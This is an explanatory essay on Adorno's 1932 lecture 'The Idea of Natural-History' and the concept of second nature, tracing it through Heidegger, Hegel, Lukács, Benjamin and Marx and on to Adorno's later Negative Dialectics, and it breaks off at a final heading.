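# Adorno's "The Idea of Natural-History" (1932) and the concept of second nature

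## What was Adorno's 1932 lecture, and what problem did it address?

*The Idea of Natural History* is a lecture that the German philosopher Theodor W. Adorno (1903–1969) gave in Frankfurt on 15 July 1932. It is about the relation between nature and history. Philosophers had usually separated the two, treating nature as what stays the same and history as what people do and change. Adorno thought this separation was false. Laws, customs and institutions that people have made often come to confront them as if nobody had made them. Adorno took the term "second nature" for such a world from the Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács. *Segunda naturaleza y apariencia en el joven Th. W. Adorno* (Montero Salas, 2024) reports that Rolf Tiedemann, the editor of Adorno's collected works, considered the lecture an unusually open statement of Adorno's philosophical programme. The first part is mostly an argument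 with Martin Heidegger, whose *Being and Time* had appeared five years earlier.

### The occasion and the text

Adorno gave the 1932 lecture to the Frankfurt branch of the Kant Society. He was 28 and a junior lecturer at the university. He had written his doctorate on the philosopher Edmund Husserl and studied composition under Alban Berg. In his inaugural lecture of May 1931, he had said that anyone who takes up philosophy must give up the illusion that thought can grasp the whole of reality. Cherchi (2014) discusses the inaugural lecture in *Natura, storia, mito. Theodor Adorno filosofo del conflitto*.

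Philosophers in Frankfurt had been arguing for some years about historicism, the view that every idea and value belongs to the age that produced it. If that view is right, it is hard to see how anything could be true or good for all times. Montero Salas places on one side Max Scheler and Ernst Troeltsch, who wanted to keep a realm of truth and ethics above historical change, and on the other the sociologist Karl Mannheim, who denied that such absolutes existed. Troeltsch had died in 1923 and Scheler in 1928, so by 1932 only Mannheim could have taken part in person, though the others' books were still disputed.

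Adorno told his audience that he had no results or system to present and only wanted to continue "the so-called Frankfurt discussion". Nobody has settled which discussion he meant. Escuela Cruz (2014), in *Hacia una filosofía materialista*, takes the phrase to cover debates in a circle that included Mannheim, the theologian Paul Tillich, the philosopher Kurt Riezler, and Max Horkheimer and Friedrich Pollock of the Institute for Social Research. Koolwaay's *Chronik zu Karl Mannheims Frankfurter Zeit* (2007) records two meetings of roughly these people. Adorno attended the first, a "Frankfurt Conversation" at Tillich's house on 27 June 1931, but its topic was the mission of Christianity in a secular civilisation, which is some way from his theme. The second fits better. On 15 July 1931, a year to the day before Adorno's lecture, Horkheimer spoke to the Kant Society on "History and Psychology",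 and Adorno, Mannheim, Tillich and Riezler all attended. Adorno also takes up Riezler's division of historicity into chance, necessity and spontaneity, so he was probably addressing colleagues whose positions he knew well.

Heidegger had spoken to the same society on 24 January 1929 about philosophical anthropology and the metaphysics of *Dasein*, his word for human existence. Rolf Wiggershaus, a historian of the Frankfurt School, read Adorno's lecture as a reply to that talk, and Vidal Mayor (2015), in *Theodor Wiesengrund-Adorno*, insists on the same reading. This reading is plausible but still a guess, because Adorno names Heidegger several times but never mentions the talk, which was by then three and a half years old.

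Adorno did not publish the lecture, though he returned to some of its themes in *Negative Dialectics* (1966). It first appeared in 1973, in the first volume of his collected works, and Robert Hullot-Kentor's English translation followed in the journal *Telos* in 1984. Hullot-Kentor notes that the only existing typescript lacks a line that the context clearly requires, just before a long quotation from the critic Walter Benjamin. Tiedemann guessed that Adorno had spoken from notes and that a stenographer missed the line. Hullot-Kentor could not confirm whether a stenographer had been at the meeting, because none of the society's records from the period survived. He also doubted the guess because the typescript has footnotes, at least one of which only Adorno could plausibly have supplied. If Adorno reviewed the text himself, perhaps for publication, he left the line out. Hullot-Kentor suggests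 he did so because the line uses "natural history" in Benjamin's sense, which would have confused the listeners. The gap is in Part II and does not affect the argument of Part I.

The title is also hard to translate. *Naturgeschichte* is the ordinary German word for natural history, the study of plants and animals, but Adorno says at once that he does not mean that. Hullot-Kentor marks the difference with a hyphen. Macdonald, in *What Would Be Different*, goes further and writes "nature-history", because "natural" seems to modify "history", whereas Adorno is concerned with the relation between nature and history and gives both equal importance.

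### What Adorno means by nature and history

In the lecture, "nature" means "what has always been", something laid down in advance that underlies history as fate and appears in it. It does not mean the object of physics or biology. Adorno says the nearest term in standard philosophical vocabulary would be "myth". Macdonald explains that a belief, custom, law or principle counts as nature whenever it is presented as resting on a necessary and permanent foundation. His example is Sophocles' Antigone, who appeals to unwritten statutes of the gods that hold for all time and whose beginning nobody knows.

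History, by contrast, is movement in which something qualitatively new occurs. A village that repeats the same rites for three hundred years has little history in this sense, despite its long past.

Adorno says that both definitions are provisional and that he wants to push the two concepts to the point where their apparent difference no longer holds. His dialectical procedure is roughly to take two opposed concepts and follow each until it proves to depend on the other. According to a seminar description from Goethe University Frankfurt, writers on the lecture keep mistaking its provisional definitions for conclusive ones. The criticism is fair, since Adorno later argues that myths themselves contain movement and conflict, which the opening definition of nature seems to rule out.

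### Scheler and the timeless values

Part I starts with nature, which for Adorno means starting with ontology, the inquiry into what being is and what basic kinds of it there are. Ontology had returned to German philosophy through phenomenology, the school of Husserl, whose members tried to describe things exactly as they appear in experience. Husserl's successors looked for a region of being that did not depend on the mind, because they wanted to escape the idealism of the Kantians, who explained the objectivity of the world by the structure of the knowing mind.

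Adorno sees a paradox in this. They could look for such a region only with the same reasoning mind that had built the idealist systems. Their question, "What is the meaning of being?", can arise only for someone to whom reality has already become strange, because nobody needs to ask it while reason and reality share a meaning. Whoever asks it is therefore in the same position as the idealist, facing a world of foreign things and finding in it a meaning that the questioner has put there.

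Adorno's first case is Scheler, who held in his early work that there are eternal values, which reason can grasp by direct intuition and which set the standard for everything in the empirical world. Adorno answers that Scheler took these supposedly eternal values from existing historical life, with all that was doubtful in it, and made them absolute, perhaps for ideological purposes. Adorno does not show this for any particular value. He seems to rely on a criticism that his listeners already knew, since Hullot-Kentor cites a student's joke from around that time that Scheler's philosophy could account equally well for the assassination of a dictator and for the failure of the plot.

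Once the timeless values are abandoned, the question about the meaning of being becomes only a question of what being properly is, not of a purpose behind things. The answer may well be that what exists has no meaning at all.

### Heidegger and historicity

By this point, in Adorno's account, the two sides had reached a stand-off. Those who thought historically said that ontology was either an empty frame that could fit around any content or a set of arbitrary absolutes like Scheler's. The ontologists replied that nobody can trace everything back to historical conditions without some prior idea of what it means for something to be historical, and that this idea already belongs to ontology.

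Heidegger's position seems to solve the problem by giving both sides what they wanted. He drops the timeless realm and makes history, in all its movement, the basic structure of being, which he calls "historicity". Cherchi quotes a 1929 definition by Herbert Marcuse, then Heidegger's student: historicity is the sense of the "is" when we say that something *is historical*. On this view nature and history are no longer opposed, since the one permanent thing about human existence is that it is historical.

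Adorno's first objection is that the structure cannot capture particular events. Someone who approaches the French Revolution with the category of historicity will find everything the category leads one to expect: the past returns and people take it up again, they act spontaneously, and causes link up with effects. None of this captures the Revolution as the particular event it was, and a remainder of sheer fact stays outside the category.

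The ontologists themselves had pointed out this remainder, but Adorno objects to how they handled it. They grouped everything that would not fit under one further heading, "contingency", and then counted contingency among the features of historicity. He grants that this is consistent, but argues that it amounts to admitting that the attempt to master the empirical has failed, because it only adds a concept for whatever the other concepts could not capture. He thinks Heidegger's "being-towards-death", the idea that human existence always stands in a relation to its own end, works in the same way, though he does not say how.

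This leads Adorno to charge Heidegger with circularity. Heidegger takes certain qualities from human existence, makes them into a structure of being, and then uses that structure to interpret the existence they came from. In Cherchi's blunt summary, we learn that history is what is historical. Adorno is inclined to agree with Heidegger that there is nothing wrong with moving in a circle if one enters it properly. But he says that entering it properly requires the interpreter to make clear by what means the interpretation proceeds, and he thinks an honest interpreter would admit to using the old idealist reason.

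Adorno gives two grounds for calling the new ontology idealist. First, it still claims to encompass all of reality, though under a single structure rather than the system of older philosophers, and this claim assumes that thought can grasp all of reality. Second, it ranks possibility above reality, because it starts with a general outline of being and the facts then have to fit into it. Adorno sees a similarity to Kant, for whom the mind supplies the categories and experience supplies the material to fill them. He expects the objection that Heidegger is no rationalist and has made room for the irrational side of life. He answers that Schopenhauer had done so too, and had arrived at his irrationalism by strictly following idealist premises.

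### How far the charge holds

A defender of Heidegger could say that Adorno misunderstands the purpose of the concept of historicity. Cherchi quotes Heidegger's remark that historicity comes before what we call history, the actual course of world events. On this defense, historicity is a condition for there being any such events. It was never meant to explain particular ones, such as the outbreak of the Revolution in 1789, which is a matter for historians. Similarly, a theory of what promising is need not settle whether a particular person kept her word.

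This seems right as an answer to the example of the French Revolution alone, but it works less well on contingency. If historicity is only a condition of events, a philosopher who describes it cannot also claim to have understood the events, and calling the unexplained part "contingent" only names it. Adorno's complaint has force against anyone who treats that naming as an achievement. We would have to check Heidegger's texts to know whether he did, and Adorno cites no passage from them.

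The charge of idealism is the weaker one. Heidegger wrote *Being and Time* largely against the picture of a subject confronting a world of objects, and he would deny that *Dasein* is such a subject. The comparison with Schopenhauer shows that an idealist philosophy can have irrational contents, but not that Heidegger's philosophy is idealist. The charge therefore depends on the point about the all-embracing whole, and a Heideggerian might well reply that a description of how human beings exist is not meant to cover the whole of reality.

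### The programme

Adorno still credits the new ontology with showing that natural and historical elements are inseparably interwoven. Separating the fixed, nature-like side from historical movement leads to false absolutes, while treating that movement as free of anything natural leads to a false spiritualism. But he wants to drop the idea of an encompassing whole and start from existing things in their particular historical shape instead of from possibilities of being.

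The philosopher therefore has two tasks. The first is to comprehend historical being "where it is most historical, as natural being". This would mean, for instance, taking a particular legal order, with its dates and authors, and showing how it has come to weigh on people like fate. The second is to comprehend nature as historical "where it seems to rest most deeply in itself as nature". This would mean taking something that appears to have no history and finding signs that it came into being and passes away. Adorno calls natural-history a change of perspective and denies that it combines the methods of the natural sciences with those of the historian.

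Scholars disagree about what kind of project the lecture is. Vidal Mayor argues, against most earlier readers, that Adorno was offering a model for interpreting particular things, not a philosophy of history of any kind, including a revised Marxist one. Adorno's wording somewhat weakens her reading, since he describes the task as a reorientation of the philosophy of history, but his insistence on concrete events and refusal of any encompassing whole support it. He drew on Lukács's account of a world of dead conventions for the first half of the task, and on Benjamin's study of Baroque drama for the second.

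## How can a world made by people come to look like nature?

### Habit and law in Hegel

"Second nature" was an expression for habit long before Lukács applied it to society, and G. W. F. Hegel thought it a good one. In the *Encyclopaedia of the Philosophical Sciences* (1830), he explains that habit is nature because it works immediately, without a fresh decision each time, and second nature because people produce this immediacy by practice. A man stands upright only as long as he wills to, but he does not notice that he is willing it. A trained musician thinks of a series of notes and the body plays them without resistance.

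Hegel thinks this mostly makes people freer. People who have hardened themselves against cold still feel it, but they can attend to other things. He admits that habit is also mechanical and that people who act from it are to that extent unfree. He thinks this matters only when the habit is bad or conflicts with another purpose, though he later remarks that the habit of living brings on death. *Freedom and slavery. Hegel on habit*, an introduction to the Dutch translation of these paragraphs, gives more weight to the loss of freedom, arguing that we need habit in order to think and be free but that it also makes slaves of us.

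Law is second nature on a larger scale. In the *Philosophy of Right*, Hegel calls the system of right "the kingdom of actualised freedom", a second nature that spirit produces out of itself. "Spirit" is his word for mind as it exists in shared institutions as well as in individuals. Roughly, he means that people are free only in name until they have laws and institutions in which they can exercise their freedom.

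Hegel did not want citizens to dwell on the fact that people had made these institutions. Montero Salas quotes a later paragraph of the same book, in which Hegel says that although a constitution came about in time, people should regard it as divine and enduring, not as something made. His remarks on legal history suggest a reason. He held that an institution's origin cannot justify it. If someone defends monasteries because monks cleared the wilderness and copied manuscripts, that defence fails once circumstances change. The same point limits critics, because showing when a law was made and who made it does not show that it is a bad law.

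Macdonald, drawing on the philosopher Christoph Menke, traces Adorno's concept to a danger that Hegel saw. A community's ethical life can "lapse" into a mechanism, in which people follow customs by rote and no longer correct them when they fail. Hegel thought this stage would pass, because spirit can free itself from forms it has outgrown. Lukács kept Hegel's description of the lapse but not his confidence that it would pass.

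### Lukács's world of convention

Lukács drafted *The Theory of the Novel* in the summer of 1914 and finished it the following winter. In his *Preface to The Theory of the Novel*, Lukács (1962) recalled that two things had prompted him to write it: the outbreak of the First World War and the shock to the European left when the social-democratic parties welcomed the war. The book opens by describing happy ages in which people could read their paths in the stars. People in the modern world instead find a "world of convention", a mass of institutions whose laws they can know perfectly well but which give them no purpose. An heir, for example, can master every rule of inheritance and predict the consequences of breaking one, and still learn nothing from the rules about how to live.

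Moretti, in *Lukács's Theory of the Novel*, compares this with the Romantic poet Novalis, who had mourned a natural world deserted by the gods. Lukács instead mourns the loss of a human meaning, in structures that people built for people. Moretti connects this loss with the sociologist Max Weber, for whom social action exists only insofar as the people acting attach a meaning to it. In the society Lukács describes, people continue to act without that meaning.

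Lukács therefore calls second nature a "charnel-house", where the inner lives that once filled the forms have rotted and the forms remain like bones. Montero Salas notes that his German word, *Schädelstätte* ("place of skulls", or Golgotha), also appears at the triumphant end of Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit*, where absolute spirit passes through Golgotha on the way to its throne. Lukács keeps the image of death but leaves out the triumph. He thought that only a "metaphysical act" could revive second nature, by reawakening the souls that had created it, and he doubted that even this was possible. Adorno objects that Lukács could imagine this revival only as a resurrection at the end of time, which leaves a philosopher with nothing to do until then.

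Adorno describes Lukács's meaningless world as an alienated world of commodities, but in the passages he quotes, Lukács writes only of convention. The obvious source for the commodities is Lukács's *History and Class Consciousness* (1923), where Lukács, writing as a Marxist, worked out the concept of reification. As Stedman Jones explains in *The Marxism of the Early Lukács*, reification is the process that makes relations between people look like relations between things, and Lukács derived it from Marx's analysis of the commodity. Lukács also uses the phrase "second nature" again in this book. In a passage quoted in The Charnel-House's *Man and Nature, Part II* (2011), he writes that people keep smashing the "natural" bonds they find, while erecting around themselves a second nature that develops just as inexorably. The later book therefore gives a cause for what the book Adorno quotes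 only describes. The made world looks like nature because people deal with one another through the exchange of goods and lose sight of their own part in making that world.

We can only infer that Adorno had this book in mind in 1932. Montero Salas discusses both of Lukács's books but does not remark on the gloss, and he says that Adorno avoided the term "reification" in the lecture. That can be true only of the technical noun, since in Hullot-Kentor's translation Adorno asks how anyone can know "this alienated, reified, dead world". Other evidence supports the link. In an article summary in Telos Press' *On Adorno's Critique of Lukács*, Timothy Hall finds that Adorno engaged throughout his life with Lukács's early writings, up to and including the book of 1923. Montero Salas also cites a letter of August 1935 in which Adorno complained that Benjamin was neglecting Lukács's concept of second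 nature and asked him for a sharper account of the nineteenth-century commodity. Adorno was probably reading the earlier book through the later one, but he does not analyse commodities in the lecture, and its argument does not depend on them.

### Benjamin and transience

Adorno needed a way to interpret the dead world without waiting for its resurrection, and he found it in Benjamin's *Origin of the German Trauerspiel* (1928). The playwrights of the *Trauerspiel*, or mourning play, a kind of Baroque drama, relied heavily on allegory, in which one thing stands for another, as a skull stands for mortality. Critics usually treated allegory as an abstract idea with a picture attached, and ranked it below the symbol. Benjamin distinguished the two by how they relate to time. In a symbol, nature appears for a moment transfigured, in the light of redemption. In an allegory, the observer sees history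 as a *facies hippocratica*, the old medical name for the face of a dying person. Whatever in history was untimely, sorrowful or unsuccessful is expressed in that face, or rather in a skull.

Adorno concludes that an allegorical image does not get its meaning by accident. A red flag on a beach means danger because people have agreed that it does, but a skull is a natural object that already contains a history, because it is what remains of somebody who lived. Baroque writers could also treat a political event as a natural one, equating the fall of a tyrant with the setting of the sun. In Benjamin's phrase, history is written on the face of nature "in the sign language of transience".

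Lukács had shown how history, once it is past, hardens into nature, and Benjamin shows that nature itself passes away and in this sense has a history. Adorno combines these ideas and concludes that nature and history meet in transience. An interpreter can understand a convention that seems to have always existed by finding in it the marks of its origin and decay, and Adorno even says that this transience is its meaning. Benjamin treats the charnel-house, which simply puzzled Lukács, as a cipher that a philosopher can start deciphering with whatever ruins and fragments are at hand.

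Adorno's argument is weak because it uses "transience" for two different things. One is natural decay, such as the withering of a leaf, which happens whatever people do. The other is the lapse of a convention, such as a law, which ends when people repeal it or stop obeying it. The fact that all things perish is no reason to think that a particular institution can be changed, let alone by the people living under it. Adorno needs the second kind of transience for his account of conventions, but the Baroque poets, who saw decay everywhere, mainly describe the first.

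Adorno calls his method of reading "constellation". He wants to group the concepts of nature, history, transience and signification around a particular historical fact to bring out what is unique about it, without defining the concepts or deriving any of them from the others. For example, someone interpreting the old rule that the eldest son inherits the land would combine several observations, none of which explains the rule alone: what in the rule passes for natural (blood, the order of birth), which families introduced it and what it meant to them, and what signs there were that it was losing its hold.

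This fits Adorno's complaint that Heidegger's general structures miss the particular event. But Adorno says he cannot analyse the logic of constellations in the lecture, and he gives no test for telling a revealing arrangement of ideas from one that is merely ingenious.

### Myth, novelty and semblance

In Part III Adorno considers the objection that he is bewitching history by passing off accidents as fate and treating them as meaningful because they look allegorical. He agrees that a philosophy which offered only the shock of seeing history as nature would deserve Hegel's gibe at Schelling, that in his night all cats are grey. He answers by separating the old from the new before showing how each turns into the other. He sees a precedent in psychoanalysis, which distinguishes archaic symbols, which evoke no associations, from symbols belonging to a person's own history, which can dissolve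 into present knowledge.

The old, mythical material contains movement. Kronos, the god with the highest power of creation, also destroys his own children. In the myths behind Greek tragedy, a guilty man is subject to fate and yet raises himself above it as a man. Adorno blames the mistaken idea that myth is static on Plato, who separated his eternal ideas from the changing world of experience and so made them static. Tragedy is the more convincing example. A god who begets children and devours them is in conflict with himself, but he could go on doing this forever, and the lecture defines history as the appearance of something new. Adorno could have strengthened the Kronos example by adding that one of the children, Zeus, escaped and overthrew him.

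Adorno's harder claim is that what is new in history appears archaic. He argues for it through the example of semblance (*Schein*). Second nature is semblance, he says, because it appears meaningful when it has lost its meaning, and because history has produced this appearance. Montero Salas places semblance in a tradition that began with Kant, who described illusions that persist after we have seen through them, much as the moon still looks larger near the horizon even to an astronomer. Adorno likewise says that we cannot dismiss semblance as mere illusion, because it expresses something that we could not describe apart from it.

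Adorno gives the example of certain houses that have an air of semblance. Whoever senses it, he says, also thinks that this has always been there and that they are only recognising it. He proposes to analyse déjà vu here. He does not say which houses he means, but a recent apartment block with a temple front would fit, because it strikes the passer-by as ancient and half-remembered. In Adorno's account, the experience brings an archaic anxiety and a foreboding that the semblance will draw everything into itself like a funnel, but it also holds a promise of reconciliation. He observes that emotion accompanies lesser works of art more than the greatest ones, and he thinks the promise is most complete where the world is most firmly closed to meaning.

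Adorno offers these as suggestions for research, writing that clarifying semblance "would be an authentic problem of natural-history". A feeling of déjà vu cannot show that its object is archaic, or even that other people share the feeling. His account of where the illusion comes from raises a further difficulty. One source he names is that we insert our own intentions, as meanings, into a reality that is foreign to us, "as occurs in allegory". This is very close to his charge against the phenomenologists in Part I, and here it would also apply to the procedure he has just borrowed from Benjamin. He could reply that a good allegorical reading brings out what the object itself expresses, as with the skull. But without a test for good readings, it is hard to tell them from readings that insert our own meanings.

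### "Second nature is, in truth, first nature"

Near the end Adorno says, "Second nature is, in truth, first nature." In the preceding sentence he says that semblance proves to be a product of history, so he cannot mean that laws and customs grow out of human nature and nobody can alter them, which is the conservative view the line resembles out of context. He must also mean more than that conventions feel natural, since he writes "in truth".

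The sentence makes better sense if "nature" has the meaning Adorno gave it at the start, which was closest to myth. On this reading, people who live under conventions they made themselves are subject to something like mythical fate, whose power is real even though they are wrong about where it comes from. Adorno supports this reading in the next sentence, where he says that the historical materials change into mythical and natural-historical ones.

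Another possible meaning concerns first nature. Adorno points out that for Lukács first nature is also alienated, since it is the nature of the natural sciences, a set of laws without purpose. The two natures are then alike because people experience both as meaningless necessity, and history has shaped both by the time people encounter them. This is compatible with the first reading, but it can easily be exaggerated into the claim that everything natural is really a social product. *The Nature of Critique* (2024) warns against that step, drawing on Jonathan Crary's work on the ruin of sleep. It argues that critics who denounce every natural limit as an ideological construct have little to say against an economy that demands endless flexibility, because the need for sleep is one of the few limits on that demand. The article turns to Adorno's natural-history for an alternative. The lecture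 partly supports this use, since Adorno criticises accounts of history that leave out its natural side as well as those that treat it as fixed. But he says almost nothing about bodies, and Macdonald holds that he is really interested only in necessity that falsely appears absolute.

### What kind of idea is natural-history?

Scholars who disagree about this sentence usually also disagree about the concept's purpose. Tom Whyman treats natural-history as "therapeutic", meant to dissolve certain philosophical anxieties that keep us from understanding reality critically. The model is the later Wittgenstein, who wanted to make philosophical problems disappear by showing the confusion behind them. *Two sorts of philosophical therapy* (Whyman 2023) examines a proposed analogy between Wittgenstein's work and that of the early Frankfurt School. The therapeutic reading fits Part I, where Adorno tries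 to remove a false choice between nature and history, and his description of natural-history as a change of perspective. It fits less well with his wish that listeners should feel shock at the dead world around them. The anxiety he describes in Part III comes from living among conventions, and better philosophy would not cure it.

Montero Salas treats semblance as central and reads the lecture as the start of a critical theory of illusion, which Adorno later developed in his work on art, knowledge and society. In favour of this reading, semblance is the only case Adorno works through at any length, and it explains why a made world looks like nature even to people who know it was made. But Adorno introduces semblance as an example of a wider pattern, and a theory of illusion alone would leave out half of his programme, the task of showing that nature is historical.

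Pensky (2004), in *Natural history*, gives more attention to that other half. He separates three strands in the concept, united by transience: a reflection on the foundations of philosophical anthropology and critical social science, a form of memory that preserves past suffering, and the "mindfulness of nature in the subject" that Adorno and Horkheimer wrote about in *Dialectic of Enlightenment*. The strand about suffering has a clear basis in the lecture, in Benjamin's lines on whatever was sorrowful and unsuccessful in history. But the phrase about mindfulness comes from a later book, so Pensky's scheme is more useful for understanding Adorno's whole career than for interpreting what he said in 1932.

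If the lecture centres on transience, however, it is open to Macdonald's objection that Adorno took only half of what Benjamin had to offer. Benjamin was less interested in transience than in a historical situation from which people could see no way out. Medieval drama had presented the futility of worldly events as a stage on the way to salvation. The German mourning play dwells on the hopelessness of earthly life and keeps postponing redemption. Benjamin contrasted it with Greek tragedy, where the hero's death breaks the hold of the old gods' law and opens the way to a new community. Nothing comparable happens in the mourning play, whose characters move through melancholy towards death. Macdonald calls this blockage, and he finds the lecture uncharacteristically optimistic because Adorno plays it down.

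The objection seems right about the argument but a little unfair to the text. Adorno quotes Benjamin on history as a petrified landscape and on the passion of the world, so his listeners heard plenty about hopelessness. But he uses these passages to show that second nature can be interpreted, and never asks what might prevent people from changing it once they have interpreted it. Baroque audiences, for example, knew that kingdoms fall, but knowing this did not help them imagine living without a king.

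## How did Adorno later apply the idea to capitalist society?

At the end of the 1932 lecture, Adorno said that he had wanted to discuss historical materialism, Marx's theory that the way a society produces its goods shapes its laws, politics and ideas. He had time for only a few sentences. He said that he submitted to "the authority of the materialist dialectic", and that one could show that his lecture merely interpreted some of the dialectic's basic elements. He did not show this or discuss any text by Marx.

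Adorno supplied the argument more than thirty years later, in lectures 13 and 14 of *History and Freedom* (2006), a course he gave in Frankfurt in 1964–65, and more fully in the chapter "World-spirit and Natural History" in *Negative Dialectics* (1966). In the chapter, he repeats the two-part programme of 1932 word for word and again describes nature and history as meeting in transience. But his main opponent is now Hegel instead of Heidegger, and he relies mostly on Marx.

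### Commodities

Marx begins *Capital* with the commodity, a thing that people make to sell. A coat has a use-value, because it keeps somebody warm, and an exchange-value, which in Marx's theory depends on the average labour time that society needs to produce it. People who produce for sale deal with one another largely through their goods. When a tailor gets less for his coats this year than last, his relation to other tailors and to his customers has changed, perhaps because somebody else has bought a sewing machine. But he will say that coats have lost value, as if value were a physical property like colour.

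Marx calls this fetishism, after the worship of objects that people have made themselves. Breitenstein (2021), in *Zerschlagen des Scheins der Naturwüchsigkeit* ("Shattering the Semblance of Natural Growth"), stresses that it is more than a mistake, because as long as people live by private ownership and wage labour, they go on producing a power over themselves, even if they understand where it comes from. Adorno similarly says that the false beliefs about commodities are as true as bloody idolatry once was, since people really did practise it and its victims died, even though the idol had no powers.

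This gave Adorno an account of how the semblance of nature comes about, which the lecture had lacked. In 1932 he had relied on the uncanny feeling that certain houses give. In 1966 he located the semblance in exchange itself, because exchanging goods as equivalents requires people to disregard the particular human beings who made them. He concluded that ideology is not a removable layer on top of social life.

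### A wage that nobody chose

Adorno quotes a passage from *Capital* on the law of accumulation, which Marx describes as "mystified into a law of nature". Accumulation is the use of profit to enlarge the capital that produced it. Roughly, the law is that wages can rise only as long as they don't seriously endanger the continued growth of capital. Marx thought the law described a particular kind of society rather than labour as such. In that society, workers exist to increase existing wealth, when the wealth ought to exist for the workers' development.

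Suppose a shirt factory pays its machinists £12 an hour. A shirt takes half an hour to sew, so the labour in it costs £6. Cloth and other costs come to £3 and shops pay £10, which leaves a profit of £1. The owner thinks that £15 an hour would be fairer. At that wage the labour in a shirt costs £7.50, and the factory loses 50p on each one. If the owner raises the price to £11.50 to restore the profit, the shops buy from a competitor. The machinists cannot hold out for £15 either, because other people will do the work for £12. Everyone here acts deliberately, but nobody has decided that an hour of sewing should be worth £12.

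The compulsion is real, since an owner who ignores it will go bankrupt. Adorno quotes Marx's remark that competition imposes the laws of capitalist production on each capitalist from outside, so that even the capitalist is only a cog. But the statement "no factory can pay £15" is not true for all time. If a legislature sets a minimum wage of £15 and applies the same standard to imported shirts, every factory can charge £11.50. People may then buy fewer shirts, and some machinists may lose their jobs. The reform is still possible, whereas no legislature can change the temperature at which iron melts.

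A minimum wage does not abolish the law of accumulation. If the legal wage rose so high that no owner could expect a profit, owners would stop investing and the machinists would lose their jobs. This ceiling on wages depends on who owns the factories and why they invest. Marx held that these arrangements were historical too, though changing them would take far more than a wage law.

Adorno can therefore call the natural laws of society both ideology and reality. They are ideology when people take them for unalterable facts, but they are real as the laws of a society that does not consciously direct itself. One of his notes for the lectures, quoted in O'Connor's *Adorno* (2008), calls these laws "capable of being abrogated". Adorno thought the wish to abolish them was the strongest motive in Marx's theory, and he objected that the official philosophy of the Soviet bloc had turned Marx's criticism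 into a science of things that never change. He also called Marx "ironically a social Darwinist", because Marx described the same struggle for survival in human society that the Social Darwinists admired and wanted people to act on, but saw it as something people might end.

### Hegel's world-spirit

Hegel held that history turns out differently from what anyone intended because a "world-spirit" realises itself in history and uses people's private aims for ends they do not see. Adorno thinks Hegel was describing a real experience. He gives the example of committees, where the worse proposal often wins although the members mean well, because they adjust to the majority or to whoever has influence. A sociologist who recorded only the members' individual opinions would miss this.

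Adorno thought Hegel was wrong to call this power spirit and to credit it with reason. He cites an early text in which Marx insists that history does nothing and fights no battles, and that only living people act and fight. In Adorno's view, Hegel mistook the combined effect of people's actions for a higher mind. That effect has become independent of them and often works against them. Adorno therefore calls the world-spirit "the ideology of natural history". Hegel saw that history had so far been a blind process, like the life of a species, and then justified it as necessary.

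In this chapter Adorno returns to the French Revolution, which he had used in 1932 to show how little Heidegger's concept of historicity explained, and now offers his own explanation. He argues that the Revolution could not have happened or succeeded if the bourgeoisie had not already held the key positions in production by 1789. But this long-term trend would hardly have prevailed at that moment without royal mismanagement and a financial crisis, and the hardship of the Parisian masses may have set off the Revolution. This treatment of the example is much better than the 1932 one because it shows how the general trend depended on particular events.

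It also brings Adorno closer to Hegel than he might like. O'Connor points out that Adorno wants to do justice to the breaks in history but then finds its unity in the growing control of nature and of human beings. Adorno says that a universal history does lead from the slingshot to the atom bomb, which makes history continuous, even if disastrous. Breitenstein notes that Marx expressly denied that the laws of capitalist production hold at all times and places, whereas Adorno treats the whole of recorded history as a history of domination. If Adorno is right, abolishing capitalism might not abolish second nature. But the passages he takes from *Capital* cannot support this wider claim by themselves.

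### Did Adorno change his mind about second nature?

In 1932 Adorno said that second nature "is, in truth, first nature". In 1966 he wrote that it remains "the negative of that, which could somehow be thought of as the first". The two statements appear to contradict each other, and scholars disagree about how much his conception changed. Breitenstein writes that O'Connor, Wussow and Schnädelbach assume it stayed the same, while Hullot-Kentor thinks Adorno modified it.

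The contradiction is mostly a matter of wording. The 1932 sentence is about the fate-like power of man-made conventions, while the 1966 sentence is about nature that people did not make. In the later text, Adorno complains that human products falsely take on the marks of nature, and that Hegel saw that the state was second nature but honoured it as if it were first nature. He thereby rules out a conservative reading that his earlier wording had encouraged.

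Adorno still thought that first and second nature are continuous. He writes that human history carries on nature's unconscious history "of devouring and being devoured". Factories that must undercut one another to survive resemble animals in this respect, although the pressure on them comes from the market. Second nature therefore continues the compulsion of first nature, but it also falsely appears to be as permanent. Adorno already had both ideas in 1932 but had not clearly separated them.

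Adorno's confidence in interpretation changed more. In the lecture, a philosopher could decipher a convention by finding the marks of its origin and decay. In *Negative Dialectics*, Adorno says that the more completely society takes hold of people's lives, the harder it is to remember that its arrangements ever came into being. He calls this condition a spell (*Bann*), which people no longer notice because hardly anyone has been far enough outside it to feel the difference. He offers slender hope, saying that a false consciousness need not last and must eventually go beyond itself. This cannot be a prediction, since people have held false beliefs for thousands of years.

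### From "people made it" to "people can change it"

People cannot always change what they have made. They exterminated the dodo, for example, and cannot bring it back by changing their habits. People can also make things without intending to. Adorno agrees with Montesquieu that no deliberate act founded the institutions of the state, and he says that second nature is the product, if not of individuals, then of the way they function together. Since these institutions did not come from a decision, people cannot undo them simply by revoking one.

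Unlike the dodo, wages exist only as long as people keep hiring, working and selling on certain terms. The inference requires that the thing depend on what people are still doing, not only on what they once did. Even then, each person may be unable to change it alone. The factory owner helps to maintain the £12 wage every day but cannot raise it alone. A change requires people who can act together and make their decision binding on those who would profit by breaking it. O'Connor finds that Adorno looks to such collective action, and at one point even to a "self-conscious global subject", but tentatively and without working the idea out. The forces that bind people into one economy may also give them the means to act together, though nothing guarantees that they will.

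There must also be a workable alternative. Adorno allows that humanity may survive only because of the social web that oppresses it, in which case destroying it would not be liberation. People must also be able to live with what they have changed. He suspects that the wrong world has damaged most of its citizens too much for them to tolerate the right one.

Macdonald calls what Adorno has in mind "blocked possibility", which shares features of Hegel's formal and real possibility. A thing is formally possible if the idea of it contains no contradiction, and really possible if the conditions for it exist. The £15 wage seems to fit between the two. The trade as a whole could pay it, and the machines and skills exist, but competition prevents any individual factory from doing so. Macdonald admits that Adorno never set out a theory of possibility.

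Showing that people made an institution therefore refutes one defence of it, namely that people could never have arranged things differently. Economists and political organisers still have to work out, case by case, whether people can change it now.

### Did Adorno miss how *Capital* is meant to work?

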